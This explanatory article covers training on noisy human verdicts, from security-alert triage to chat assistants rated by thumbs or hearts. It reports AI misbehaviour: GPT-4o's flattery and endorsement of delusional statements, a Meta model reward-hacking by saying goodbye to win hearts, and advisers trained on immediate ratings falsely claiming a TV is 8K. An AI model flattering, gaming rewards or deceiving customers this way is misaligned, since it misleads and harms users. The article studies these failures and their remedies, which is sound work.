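| Priority after correction | Points earned | Deferring pays if the chance of a correction is above |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 9 | 36% |
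| High | 7 | 42% |
| Medium | 5 | 50% |
| Low | 3 | 63% |
| Normal | 1 | 83% |

Under this rule, the system therefore queries the analyst more readily when a mistake would be serious. However, the penalty for an unnecessary query is the same whether the analyst is idle or has 100 alerts waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a version in which the penalty for deferring to experts depends on how busy they are.

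The model gets no reward for accepting the classifier's priority for an alert, whether or not that priority was right, so it gets no feedback on the mistakes it accepts. Random choices partly make up for this by sending analysts some alerts whose priority the model would otherwise have accepted. The model makes 75% of its decisions at random at first and, by the formula Jalalvand and colleagues give, still makes about 7% at random at the end of the experiment.

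The researchers simulated 12 weeks of work on two public datasets, with about 400 alerts an hour and one analyst who had 48 minutes an hour to review them. In one dataset, the system handled nearly all the critical alerts and gave 97.7% of those it handled the right priority. The figure was 84.1% for the classifier alone and 86.4% for a fixed rule that deferred alerts when the classifier was unsure.

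The results on the other dataset are less convincing, because the analyst ran out of time. The system handled only 10% of alerts, including 348 of the 553 critical ones, and got all 348 right. Jalalvand and colleagues compare this with 62.4% for the classifier alone, or about 345 of the 553. But the system took alerts in order of the classifier's priority, so the 348 it reached may have been mostly ones the classifier had already ranked correctly. The other 205 kept the classifier's priority. If those were typical critical alerts, about 86% of the 553 ended up with the right priority, but if they were the ones the classifier had ranked too low, the figure is 63%, hardly better than the classifier alone.

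The simulated analyst was also never wrong, because the researchers took its answers from the datasets' labels. A real analyst might agree with the classifier that an attack is harmless. The model would then lose 5 points for referring the alert to the analyst and become less likely to refer similar ones. The system also stores each verdict and applies it to later identical alerts, so it would repeat the mistake.

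### Estimating each reviewer's error rates

If several analysts judge the same alerts, their disagreements show who makes more mistakes. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to measure this in 1979. It needs no correct answers to start from:

1. Take the majority verdict on each alert as a first guess at the truth.
2. Use those guesses to estimate the share of alerts that are attacks, and each analyst's μ and ν.
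3. Use those rates to recalculate the chance that each alert is an attack.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 can overturn a majority verdict. Suppose 10% of alerts are attacks. Ana misses 10% of attacks and wrongly escalates 2% of benign alerts, while Ben and Cal each miss 40% and wrongly escalate 30%. Ana escalates an alert that the other two close. An attack would produce these verdicts with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.0144, and a benign alert with probability 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.0088. The chance that this alert is an attack is therefore 0.0144 / (0.0144 + 0.0088), or 62%.

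The method generally needs at least three analysts. With two, there are five unknowns (the attack rate and two error rates for each analyst), but the four possible pairs of verdicts give only three independent frequencies. With three, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies. A centre where one person judges each alert would need to have several analysts judge the same alerts, at least on a sample. A corrected training loss could also use the estimated error rates to account for wrong verdicts without changing any labels.

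Dawid and Skene assumed that analysts make mistakes independently among alerts with the same true answer. If two analysts each miss 20% of attacks independently, only 4% of attacks will get past both. But if both miss the same 20%, because those attacks look like routine maintenance, the second analyst will catch none of the attacks the first one missed. As with the hotline workers, their shared mistakes then look like correct verdicts because they agree, and the method rates both analysts too highly.

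### Flagging verdicts that contradict a model

Confident learning works with a single verdict per alert. It trains a model on the existing labels and looks for labels that clearly conflict with the model's predictions. A model can memorise wrong labels it was trained on, so developers usually use out-of-sample predictions. They split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.

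Here are ten alerts with a model's out-of-sample estimates:

| Analyst's verdict | Estimated chance of an attack | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 45% | 15% |
| Escalated | 5%, 30%, 55%, 70% | 40% |

The method uses these averages as thresholds. It counts an alert as a confident attack if its attack estimate is at least 40%, the average among escalated alerts, and as confidently benign if the estimate is at most 15%, the average among closed alerts. It sets aside alerts in between.

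| | Confidently benign | In between | Confident attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Escalated | 1 | 1 | 2 |

It flags two alerts, the closed one at 45% and the escalated one at 5%. A simpler rule would flag every label that the model rates as less likely than the alternative. It would flag the escalated alerts at 5% and 30% but not the closed one at 45%, which may be a missed attack. Separate thresholds help because a model trained on few attacks tends to give even real ones a low probability.

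The counts can also be used to estimate the total number of errors. One in five of the confident predictions for closed alerts contradicts the verdict, which suggests 1.2 errors among all six closed alerts. For escalated alerts, one in three contradicts the verdict, which suggests about 1.3 errors among all four. One version of the method uses these totals to decide how many labels to flag in each group, starting with those to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

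### How well the detectors work

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared 25 versions of wrong-label detectors on image and tabular datasets, some with artificial errors and others with real ones. Each detector could pick as many labels for review as the dataset had wrong labels. The researchers assumed that the reviewer corrected every error among the picked labels, then measured the share of errors left.

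The most reliable detector overall was a new combination of two techniques. A model tends to learn general patterns before it memorises individual wrong labels, so the detector averages the model's predictions across its many passes through the training data. It then ranks the labels by how far the recorded label's score falls below the best alternative's.

| Dataset | Labels wrong at the start | Errors left, averaged predictions | Errors left, confident learning as in the example | Errors left, confident learning with error totals |
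|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud, artificial errors | 20% | 11% | 37% | 36% |
| Small photographs, real errors | 40% | 13% | 28% | 17% |
| Clothing, real errors | 38% | 28% | 42% | 38% |
| Food, real errors | 19% | 35% | 66% | 45% |

The averaged predictions still found more errors on the image datasets when Pickler and colleagues let confident learning set the number of labels to flag, as it normally does. They ran this test because a fixed number could put confident learning at a disadvantage. They also found that most of the other detectors did better with predictions from a model trained on the label being checked, so splitting the data is often unnecessary.

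The card-fraud test is the closest to security alerts, but it was easier than the real task. The researchers had reduced the data so that one transaction in three was fraudulent, and they had created the errors by changing labels at random. Analysts' mistakes instead cluster on attacks that look harmless, which a model trained on their verdicts is also likely to classify as harmless.

### Spending a limited review budget

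A detector ranks the cases, but somebody still has to review them. Active relabelling assigns a fixed number of reviews to the labels most likely to be wrong, and developers can retrain the model after each batch to improve the ranking.

Bernhardt and colleagues (2022) tested this on ordinary photographs and chest X-rays in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*. They ranked images by how doubtful the label looked, but moved ambiguous images down the list because reviewers would disagree about them and use up the budget. In their simulations, this corrected labels up to four times as effectively as reviewing images at random. The researchers had better labels to compare with, which a security centre seldom has.

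An analyst's time is sometimes better spent on less likely errors that would do more harm. In the ten-alert example, using a budget of two reviews on the likeliest errors would mean choosing the escalated alerts at 5% and 30%, because the model gives their labels the lowest probability. But an investigator has already looked at those alerts. If a missed attack does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary investigation, the expected harm is 0.45 × 20, or 9, for the closed alert at 45% and 5 for the closed alert at 25%, but only 0.95 for the escalated alert at 5%. A centre that weighs the harm of each error would review the two closed alerts first.

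### When the apparent mistake is a real attack

A model may be unable to distinguish rare attacks from labelling mistakes. For example, suppose 1,000 alerts are nearly identical in the recorded data. Of these, 990 are harmless and ten come from a new kind of attack, which analysts recognised because of an email that the detection software never received. The model gives each alert about a 1% chance of being an attack, so confident learning flags the ten correct escalations as labelling errors.

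If the developers delete the flagged alerts, the training data will contain 990 harmless examples of this pattern and no attacks, so the next model will learn to close such alerts with more confidence. If they also delete the flagged alerts from the test data, missing all ten attacks will not lower a model's score.

Pickler and colleagues cite earlier work in which deleting suspicious labels improved models even though the detector made mistakes, because the wrong labels did more harm than the lost data. This finding is plausible when every category has thousands of examples, but it is a poor guide when a category has only ten.

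A review before deletion would help only if the reviewer had better information. Someone who sees only the alert, without the email, will probably agree with the model that it was harmless. The reviewer should see everything the first analyst saw, and preferably more, but should give a verdict before learning the analyst's or the model's verdict. Developers can also exempt attacks that an investigation has confirmed, so that no detector can remove them. The benchmark can't show how much these precautions matter, because its reviewers never made mistakes.

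### Relabelling old alerts after an incident

A confirmed incident gives better evidence than another opinion. Suppose investigators discover in October that an intruder has been using an employee's account since March. Analysts closed all 40 alerts that the account set off in that time. From the logs, the investigators determine that the intruder caused 12 of them and the employee's ordinary work caused the other 28.

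The company should relabel only the 12 alerts with wrong verdicts, because marking all 40 as attacks would correct those 12 errors but add 28 new ones. Turcotte and colleagues faced the same problem in the simulated dataset, where harmless alerts continued during attacks. They counted an alert as malicious only if the event that triggered it was part of the attack.

The company should also keep the original verdicts and record when it corrected them. A model that uses past verdicts as inputs, as AACT does, should train on the corrected label for each alert, but its inputs should be the other verdicts as they stood when the alert arrived. Otherwise its inputs for an alert in April would include facts that nobody knew until October, and it would perform better in testing than it could in use.

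Developers can also use the 12 alerts to test a cleaning method, by running it on the data as they stood before October and counting how many of the 12 it flags. If it flags only one, the method is poor at finding this kind of mistake, even if it did well on a benchmark. The company can then look for other alerts that analysts closed for the same reason, such as those in the same bulk closure, and review them with the new evidence.

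Relabelling can correct wrong verdicts only on attacks that somebody eventually discovers. The others stay labelled benign however long the company waits, just as card fraud stays labelled legitimate if no cardholder notices it.

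## Chat assistants trained on thumbs up and thumbs down

People ask chat assistants whether a rash needs a doctor, whether to take out a loan or how to answer a landlord's letter. Users judge the answers by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, often before they know whether the advice was any good. The company that runs the assistant usually doesn't learn how things turned out, so it can rarely correct these verdicts later, as a security company can when it discovers a break-in that an analyst missed.

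### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a larger role in training GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs ratings.

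OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

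OpenAI doesn't blame the ratings alone. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past chats and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It doesn't report training a version without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

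The account gives no weights for the signals, but invented ones show how a new signal can tip the balance:

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the main signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score from the thumbs signal | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total, with 10% of the weight on thumbs | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Total, with 40% of the weight on thumbs | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Neither signal changes between the last two rows. Once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight, training favours the flattering answer.

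OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before launch, and people seemed to like the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of users. But the test's measures included thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it for the same reason it had done well in training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI launched the update because users liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

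OpenAI then promised to treat issues such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That might reduce flattery that people tire of, but a person can be satisfied for years with a bad pension plan. Asking again once the result is known would test the advice better. OpenAI did not promise to stop training on ratings, and wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

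### How single ratings become a reward

Users rate few answers, and an answer that the model has only just written has no rating at all. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict the rating. It reads the conversation and the answer and produces a score s, which they convert into a probability of a thumbs-up:

P(yes) = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The reward model's loss is −ln P(yes) after a thumbs-up and −ln(1 − P(yes)) after a thumbs-down, where P(yes) is its predicted probability of a thumbs-up. If it predicts 80%, the loss is 0.22 after a thumbs-up and 1.61 after a thumbs-down. Training reduces the average loss. If 70 of 100 similar answers got a thumbs-up, the average is lowest when the model predicts 70% for all of them. Developers can then use the reward model's scores to train the chat model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

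Most reward models learn from pairs of answers rather than single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. A rater picks the better of two answers to the same question, and the loss depends on the difference between their scores. Anything the two answers share, such as the topic or the rater's mood, cancels out. It doesn't cancel out in single ratings, so a thumbs-up may reflect the rater's good mood rather than the quality of the answer.

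Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns from single labeled answers instead of pairs. They took a public set of paired answers and randomly discarded one from each pair. They labeled the remaining answer "yes" if annotators had preferred it and "no" if they hadn't. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better answer in test pairs than one trained on full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. This was an easy test for single labels, however, because the annotators had seen both answers before choosing, whereas real users see one answer and most don't rate it.

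### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta's assistant lets users react to an answer with a heart. Han and colleagues at Meta chose hearts as their training signal partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This correlation concerns loyalty to the product and is only weak evidence of the quality of the advice.

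Only about 0.1% of answers got a heart. The researchers raised the share with hearts to 10% in a set of a million answers, labelled every answer without one as a no, and trained a reward model on the set. The card company likewise recorded undisputed payments as genuine, but here users almost always stay silent. If half of all answers deserved a heart, the miss rate, μ, would be 99.8%.

A high miss rate spoils the ranking of answers only if it varies between kinds of conversation, and the rate for hearts does vary. Hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and they often mark a friendly goodbye. Someone who gets a correct answer about a tax deadline may have no reason to send one. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes penalised proper refusals, because people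 seldom send a heart when an assistant declines to help. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias.

However, the reward model predicted users' reactions well. The researchers used it to score ten earlier versions of the chat model, none of which had been optimised for hearts, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts in live tests. They then trained three new versions with the same weights for helpfulness and safety but different weights for hearts, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

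| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. Han and colleagues write that the model gained them while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but the version with the most hearts scored 16% lower on helpfulness. That score comes from another reward model, trained on annotators' choices, so it is an imperfect measure too.

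The "bye" row shows reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing more of what the score is meant to measure. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The version with the highest weight on hearts began ending conversations for no reason and repeatedly said goodbye when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Han and colleagues limited the problem by choosing a smaller weight, and suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores high for helpfulness.

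### Four biases in models of user ratings

Another team at Meta later decided not to use user ratings as a direct reward. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict several user reactions, including thumbs up, and found four biases:

- Users often skip the rating when the assistant asks a clarifying question, and rate the final answer instead. The model of their ratings then favours long answers over questions.
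- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when messages are full of thanks and good wishes. The model then rewards flattery. Nie and colleagues say that this reproduces the problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests. The model can predict ratings by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the answer.
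- The model relies too much on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little on the latest answer.

The first bias would be particularly harmful in an assistant that gives advice. If a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, the assistant may need to ask the child's weight before it can answer safely. If the reward model was trained on few thumbs-ups for such questions, the assistant will learn to guess instead of asking.

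The last two biases can make a reward model look better than it is. Recognising a conversation's topic or history helps the model predict which conversations ended in a thumbs-up, but it doesn't help the model choose between two answers to the same prompt, which share both. Han and colleagues' reward model had an AUC of 0.85 at picking out answers with hearts, but the answers came from different conversations, so some of that accuracy may have come from recognising friendly chats.

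Nie and colleagues still use the thumbs-up model, but only to help select training examples. Their system generates several answers to a prompt, ranks them mainly with a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, and keeps the best answer if it scores high enough. This leaves the chat model less room to exploit quirks in the ratings than if every training step rewarded high ratings.

A reward model for user conversations scored the twelfth version's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, far more than usual. A reward model for internal test conversations did so only 43.7% of the time, and in the live test, average engagement among active users was 2.9% lower. The team now aims to keep these win rates below 65%, because it believes a larger apparent improvement probably means the chat model is exploiting a weakness in the scoring. Those reward models had learned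 mainly from trained annotators, so replacing users' clicks with professional judgements doesn't remove the risk. The team was also aiming for engagement, and a product can keep people talking while giving them bad advice.

### KTO, which trains directly on ratings

Developers can also train a chat model on ratings of single answers without building a reward model. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024) proposed one such method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), an earlier method that also needs no separate reward model but requires pairs of answers. KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge gains and losses from a reference point and mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

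KTO first measures how much training has changed the chance that the model will write a particular answer:

r = ln(chance under the current model / chance under the original model).

If the answer has become twice as likely, r is ln 2, or about 0.69. The reference point, z, is an estimate of the average r for answers that the current model writes. The loss is then

loss after a thumbs-up = w_up × [1 − σ(β(r − z))],

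loss after a thumbs-down = w_down × [1 − σ(β(z − r))],

where σ is the same function as before and β sets how sharply the loss responds to changes in r. Training therefore raises r above the reference point for answers with a thumbs-up and lowers it for those with a thumbs-down. The weights can compensate for unequal numbers. With 10,000 thumbs-ups and 1,000 thumbs-downs, a developer might count each thumbs-down ten times.

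Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or outperformed DPO in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. For most of these comparisons, they split existing preference pairs into single ratings, so the data were less noisy than users' clicks.

KTO also limits the effect of ratings that strongly contradict what the model has learned. The size of the push from one rating depends on the slope of σ, which is steepest at the reference point. If the current model already favours an answer so much that β(r − z) is 4, a thumbs-down pushes it only about 7% as hard as it would at the reference point. In contrast, if a reward model with the ordinary loss gives the answer a score of 4, or a 98% chance of approval, a thumbs-down pushes it at 98% of full strength.

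Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) gives less weight to ratings that strongly conflict with what the model has learned. This helps when a thumbs-down was accidental, but it is harmful when the thumbs-down came from a pharmacist who had spotted a dangerous dose in an answer that everyone else liked. KTO also doesn't protect against flattery, because the misleading thumbs-ups are consistent with one another and so are not discounted.

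### Correcting the loss for known noise rates

If developers know how often ratings are wrong, they can correct the training loss for those errors instead of finding and removing the wrong ratings. A good answer is one that deserves a thumbs-up by whatever standard the developers choose, such as a doctor's opinion.

The aim is to find a corrected loss for each rating, written C(yes) and C(no), that equals the true loss on average. A good answer gets a thumbs-up with probability 1 − μ and a thumbs-down with probability μ. A bad one gets a thumbs-up with probability ν and a thumbs-down with probability 1 − ν. This gives two equations:

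(1 − μ) × C(yes) + μ × C(no) = loss(yes),

ν × C(yes) + (1 − ν) × C(no) = loss(no).

To eliminate C(no), multiply the first by 1 − ν and the second by μ, then subtract. The factor in front of C(yes) becomes (1 − μ)(1 − ν) − μν, which simplifies to 1 − μ − ν. Dividing by it gives

C(yes) = [(1 − ν) × loss(yes) − μ × loss(no)] / (1 − μ − ν),

and the same steps for the other rating give

C(no) = [(1 − μ) × loss(no) − ν × loss(yes)] / (1 − μ − ν).

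With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, these become

C(yes) = [0.9 × loss(yes) − 0.2 × loss(no)] / 0.7,

C(no) = [0.8 × loss(no) − 0.1 × loss(yes)] / 0.7.

For a good answer, 80% of ratings are yes and 20% are no. In the average of the corrected losses, loss(yes) has a weight of (0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.7, which is 1, and loss(no) has a weight of (−0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.7, which is 0. The average is therefore loss(yes), as it should be. For a bad answer, the same calculation gives loss(no).

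The reward model that gives an answer an 80% chance of a thumbs-up has true losses of 0.22 for a good answer and 1.61 for a bad one. The table shows what happens to a good answer as the ratings get noisier:

| Noise rates | Corrected loss after a yes | Corrected loss after a no | Average for a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.2, ν = 0.1 | −0.17 | 1.81 | 0.22 |
| μ = 0.45, ν = 0.45 | −6.02 | 7.85 | 0.22 |

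The average is right in both rows, but in the second it comes from large positive and negative numbers that nearly cancel. The gap between the two corrected losses is the ordinary gap, 1.39, divided by 1 − μ − ν. As μ + ν approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero, and a single click can change the loss by a large amount. Developers would need about 76 times as many ratings in the second row as in the first to estimate the average loss for good answers with the same precision. Small errors in the estimated noise rates also have much larger effects in the second row.

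Hearts would be an extreme case. With μ at 99.8% and ν at zero, each heart would count as 500 times loss(yes) minus 499 times loss(no), so a few hearts sent by accident could dominate training.

Negative losses cause problems even at moderate noise rates. After a thumbs-up, the model can keep lowering the corrected loss by moving its prediction closer to 100%, because loss(no) grows without limit and has a minus sign in the corrected loss. Thumbs-downs on similar answers normally counteract this. But a large model that memorises individual ratings can fit each answer separately and drive the loss towards minus infinity. The proof that the correction is right on average doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a fixed model.

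### CleanRM and noise that varies between answers

One pair of noise rates can't describe users who usually recognise a broken web link but often like a confident, wrong legal answer. CleanRM, the method by Pan and colleagues, estimates μ and ν for every answer with the help of a small set of clean judgements:

1. A neural network reads each prompt and answer and guesses the two noise rates.
2. The method corrects each rating with the Rogan–Gladen formula, as the insurer did with its share of yes verdicts, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. With rates of 0.2 and 0.1, a yes becomes 1.29 and a no becomes −0.14. These average 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones.
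3. It compares the recovered ratings with the clean set by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one collection of points onto another. The cost of matching two answers rises with the difference between their texts and the difference between their ratings.
4. It adjusts the network's guesses to reduce the total cost, then repeats the process.
5. It trains a reward model with the corrected loss, using each answer's own estimated rates.

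Suppose users approve of 70% of flattering answers about investments, while financial experts approve of 30% of similar ones. The comparison in step 3 shows that users rate these answers too generously. It doesn't determine μ and ν separately, because μ = 0 with ν = 0.57 and μ = 0.1 with ν = 0.61 fit the difference equally well. But either pair corrects the 70% to 30%, so the reward model should learn nearly the same thing from both. A company that wanted the separate rates could ask the experts to judge answers that users had already rated, and count the disagreements.

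The clean set must also be a fair sample. Pan and colleagues suggest obtaining it through targeted expert audits or repeated annotation. If the experts looked only at answers that had drawn complaints, the set would contain too many bad answers, and CleanRM would wrongly treat part of that excess as noise in the ratings. Auditing a random sample of answers would avoid this.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets. They turned existing scores into yes-or-no labels, kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, with a probability that varied by answer. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the clean test labels that the reward model explains. A negative value means a constant guess would have done better.

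| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Corrected loss, one noise rate for everything | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Using a single noise rate brought only part of the improvement, which supports estimating rates separately for each answer. CleanRM's lead over the best rival was small on UltraFeedback. On each of the three datasets, some rivals had a lower average absolute error, so the choice of measure affects how good the method looks.

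The researchers also used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of dialogues about safety, to train two chat models. They then tried to trick the chat models into giving harmful answers, and another AI model judged the responses. On HarmBench, a standard test of this kind, one chat model gave safe responses 79% of the time with CleanRM, compared with 67% with no correction and 75% with the best competing method. For the other chat model, the figures were 70%, 52% and 67%, in the same order.

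In all these tests, the researchers created the noise by flipping labels, so a "clean" label was just one they hadn't flipped. In UltraFeedback, even the original scores came from GPT-4 rather than people. The tests show that CleanRM can recover labels after a known kind of damage, but not that it can recover the quality of medical or legal advice from real users' clicks. That would depend above all on who supplied the clean judgements.

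### When test accuracy hides damaged labels

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on test data, but that accuracy may hardly change when many training labels are wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) showed this with pairwise labels, for which annotators had chosen the better of two answers. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 0% to 50% of the training pairs, then trained reward models of two sizes.

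Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped, and the smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% even with 30% swapped. But the average difference between the scores of the better and worse answers shrank quickly, halving when Wu had swapped about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

The score difference can change while accuracy stays the same, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time. A reward model that fits this scores A higher than B by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. Randomly swapping 20% of the labels reduces A's win rate to 68% and the score difference to 0.75. The difference nearly halves, but A still scores higher, so accuracy on this pair is the same.

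A smaller lead isn't necessarily harmful, since halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged. Wu therefore tested whether reward models trained on swapped labels also chose worse answers. For each of 200 prompts, a chat model wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored that choice. The benefit of choosing from more answers shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and at 50% it disappeared. The scores from the models trained on swapped labels kept rising with the number of answers, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

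The result at 50% is the most dramatic but also the easiest to notice, because accuracy had also fallen to chance by then. The range between 10% and 30% is more worrying, since a routine check could miss the damage. The reference model was itself a reward model, trained on labels that may have had errors too.

The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly erased the difference between good and bad answers, while swapping them on the 30% with the widest gap left it largely intact. People are likely to make more mistakes on close calls, so a test with random errors may understate the damage from real ones.

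Some people may not notice when a system records the wrong choice. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 participants chose between two AI answers and then explained their choice. On some trials, the page that asked for the explanation secretly showed the answer they had rejected. Participants missed the switch in 91% of the 200 trials, and some justified the rejected answer in detail. This suggests that many preferences were weak, but participants may also have missed the switch because the page showed only one answer or because they trusted the website.

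Wu's percentages don't carry over to thumbs ratings. Swapped pairs produce symmetrical errors, whereas users may approve of bad answers far more often than they reject good ones. Single ratings also lack a second answer to compare against, so the effects of topic and mood don't cancel out. But relying on accuracy is at least as risky when the test labels are also thumbs ratings, because the scores of a reward model that has learned to reward flattery will match the ratings of users who like flattery.

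Noise in the test labels can also hide an improvement. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of answers, and trained a reward model on one judgement per pair, chosen at random. When tested against single judgements, the model was 60.2% accurate, barely above the 59.0% of a model without this training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0%. Those pairs are probably easier than average, but the model had clearly learned something from the noisy training labels that hardly showed up when it was tested against noisy labels.

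## AI advisers rated before and after the outcome is known

A user who gives a thumbs-up to a chat assistant's pension advice is partly predicting how the advice will turn out, and much of what they know about the pension may have come from the assistant. The assistant can therefore earn a good rating either by giving good advice or by making the user too optimistic. An adviser can make a product sound better than it is, much as GPT-4o flattered its users.

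One remedy is to ask evaluators for their ratings later, when they know what happened. If that would take too long, developers can simulate an outcome and show it to the evaluators before they give a rating.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) divide a customer's encounter with an adviser into the conversation and what the customer does afterwards. Let s be the facts that matter, such as whether a television has the resolution the customer needs, and let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the benefit the customer can expect from acting on z when the facts are s.

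The foresight value is the benefit the customer expects, given what they now believe:

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z),

where Σ means a sum over all the possible facts, and b(s | z) is the probability the customer gives to each after hearing the advice. The hindsight value uses the probabilities of a world model, a model that predicts what will happen, instead of the customer's:

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s, z).

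The advice affects what the customer does in both formulas, but it affects the probability assigned to each set of facts only in the first.

Suppose a shop's cheapest television has no resolution listed, and 30% of such sets are 8K. A customer who needs 8K gains 1 by buying a set that has it, loses 1 by buying one that doesn't, and gets 0 by leaving.

| The adviser's answer | Customer's belief that it is 8K | Customer's choice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
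|---|---|---|---|---|
| The resolution isn't listed | 30% | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| It is 8K | 90% | Buys | 0.8 | −0.4 |

Training would favour the false answer if it used ratings from the end of the conversation, and the honest one if it used ratings from after the delivery.

### Experiments with simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested this in three settings: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three options, though some features were unspecified. The customer couldn't see the features and had to ask. The researchers collected feedback as follows:

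1. A simulated customer with a firm requirement talks to the chatbots of two competing shops.
2. The customer decides whether to buy one of the options.
3. With hindsight feedback, the customer then learns whether the purchase met the requirement. Immediate feedback leaves this step out.
4. The customer says which shop gave the better service.

For each setting, Llama chatbots with 7 or 8 billion parameters were trained on 10,000 of these comparisons. In the main experiments, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customer and simulated the outcomes, so no human feedback went into the training.

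Both main measures run from −1 to 1. Satisfaction is a five-point rating rescaled to this range. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase fails the requirement. Otherwise, it is the lowest price that would have met the requirement divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,400 when a $1,000 set would have been enough scores 0.71.

The table shows the shopping results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained it with DPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains the chatbot against a reward model.

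| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight feedback | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight feedback | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With PPO and immediate feedback, satisfaction was about 4.9 out of 5. But a failed purchase counts as −1, the lowest possible value, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. They would have been better off buying nothing, which counts as 0. Hindsight feedback made the chatbot useful on average, though its average of 0.18 is only slightly better than buying nothing. Satisfaction fell to about 3.8, which might worry a company that judges its chatbot by ratings.

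In the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction while lowering true utility, and hindsight feedback improved utility.

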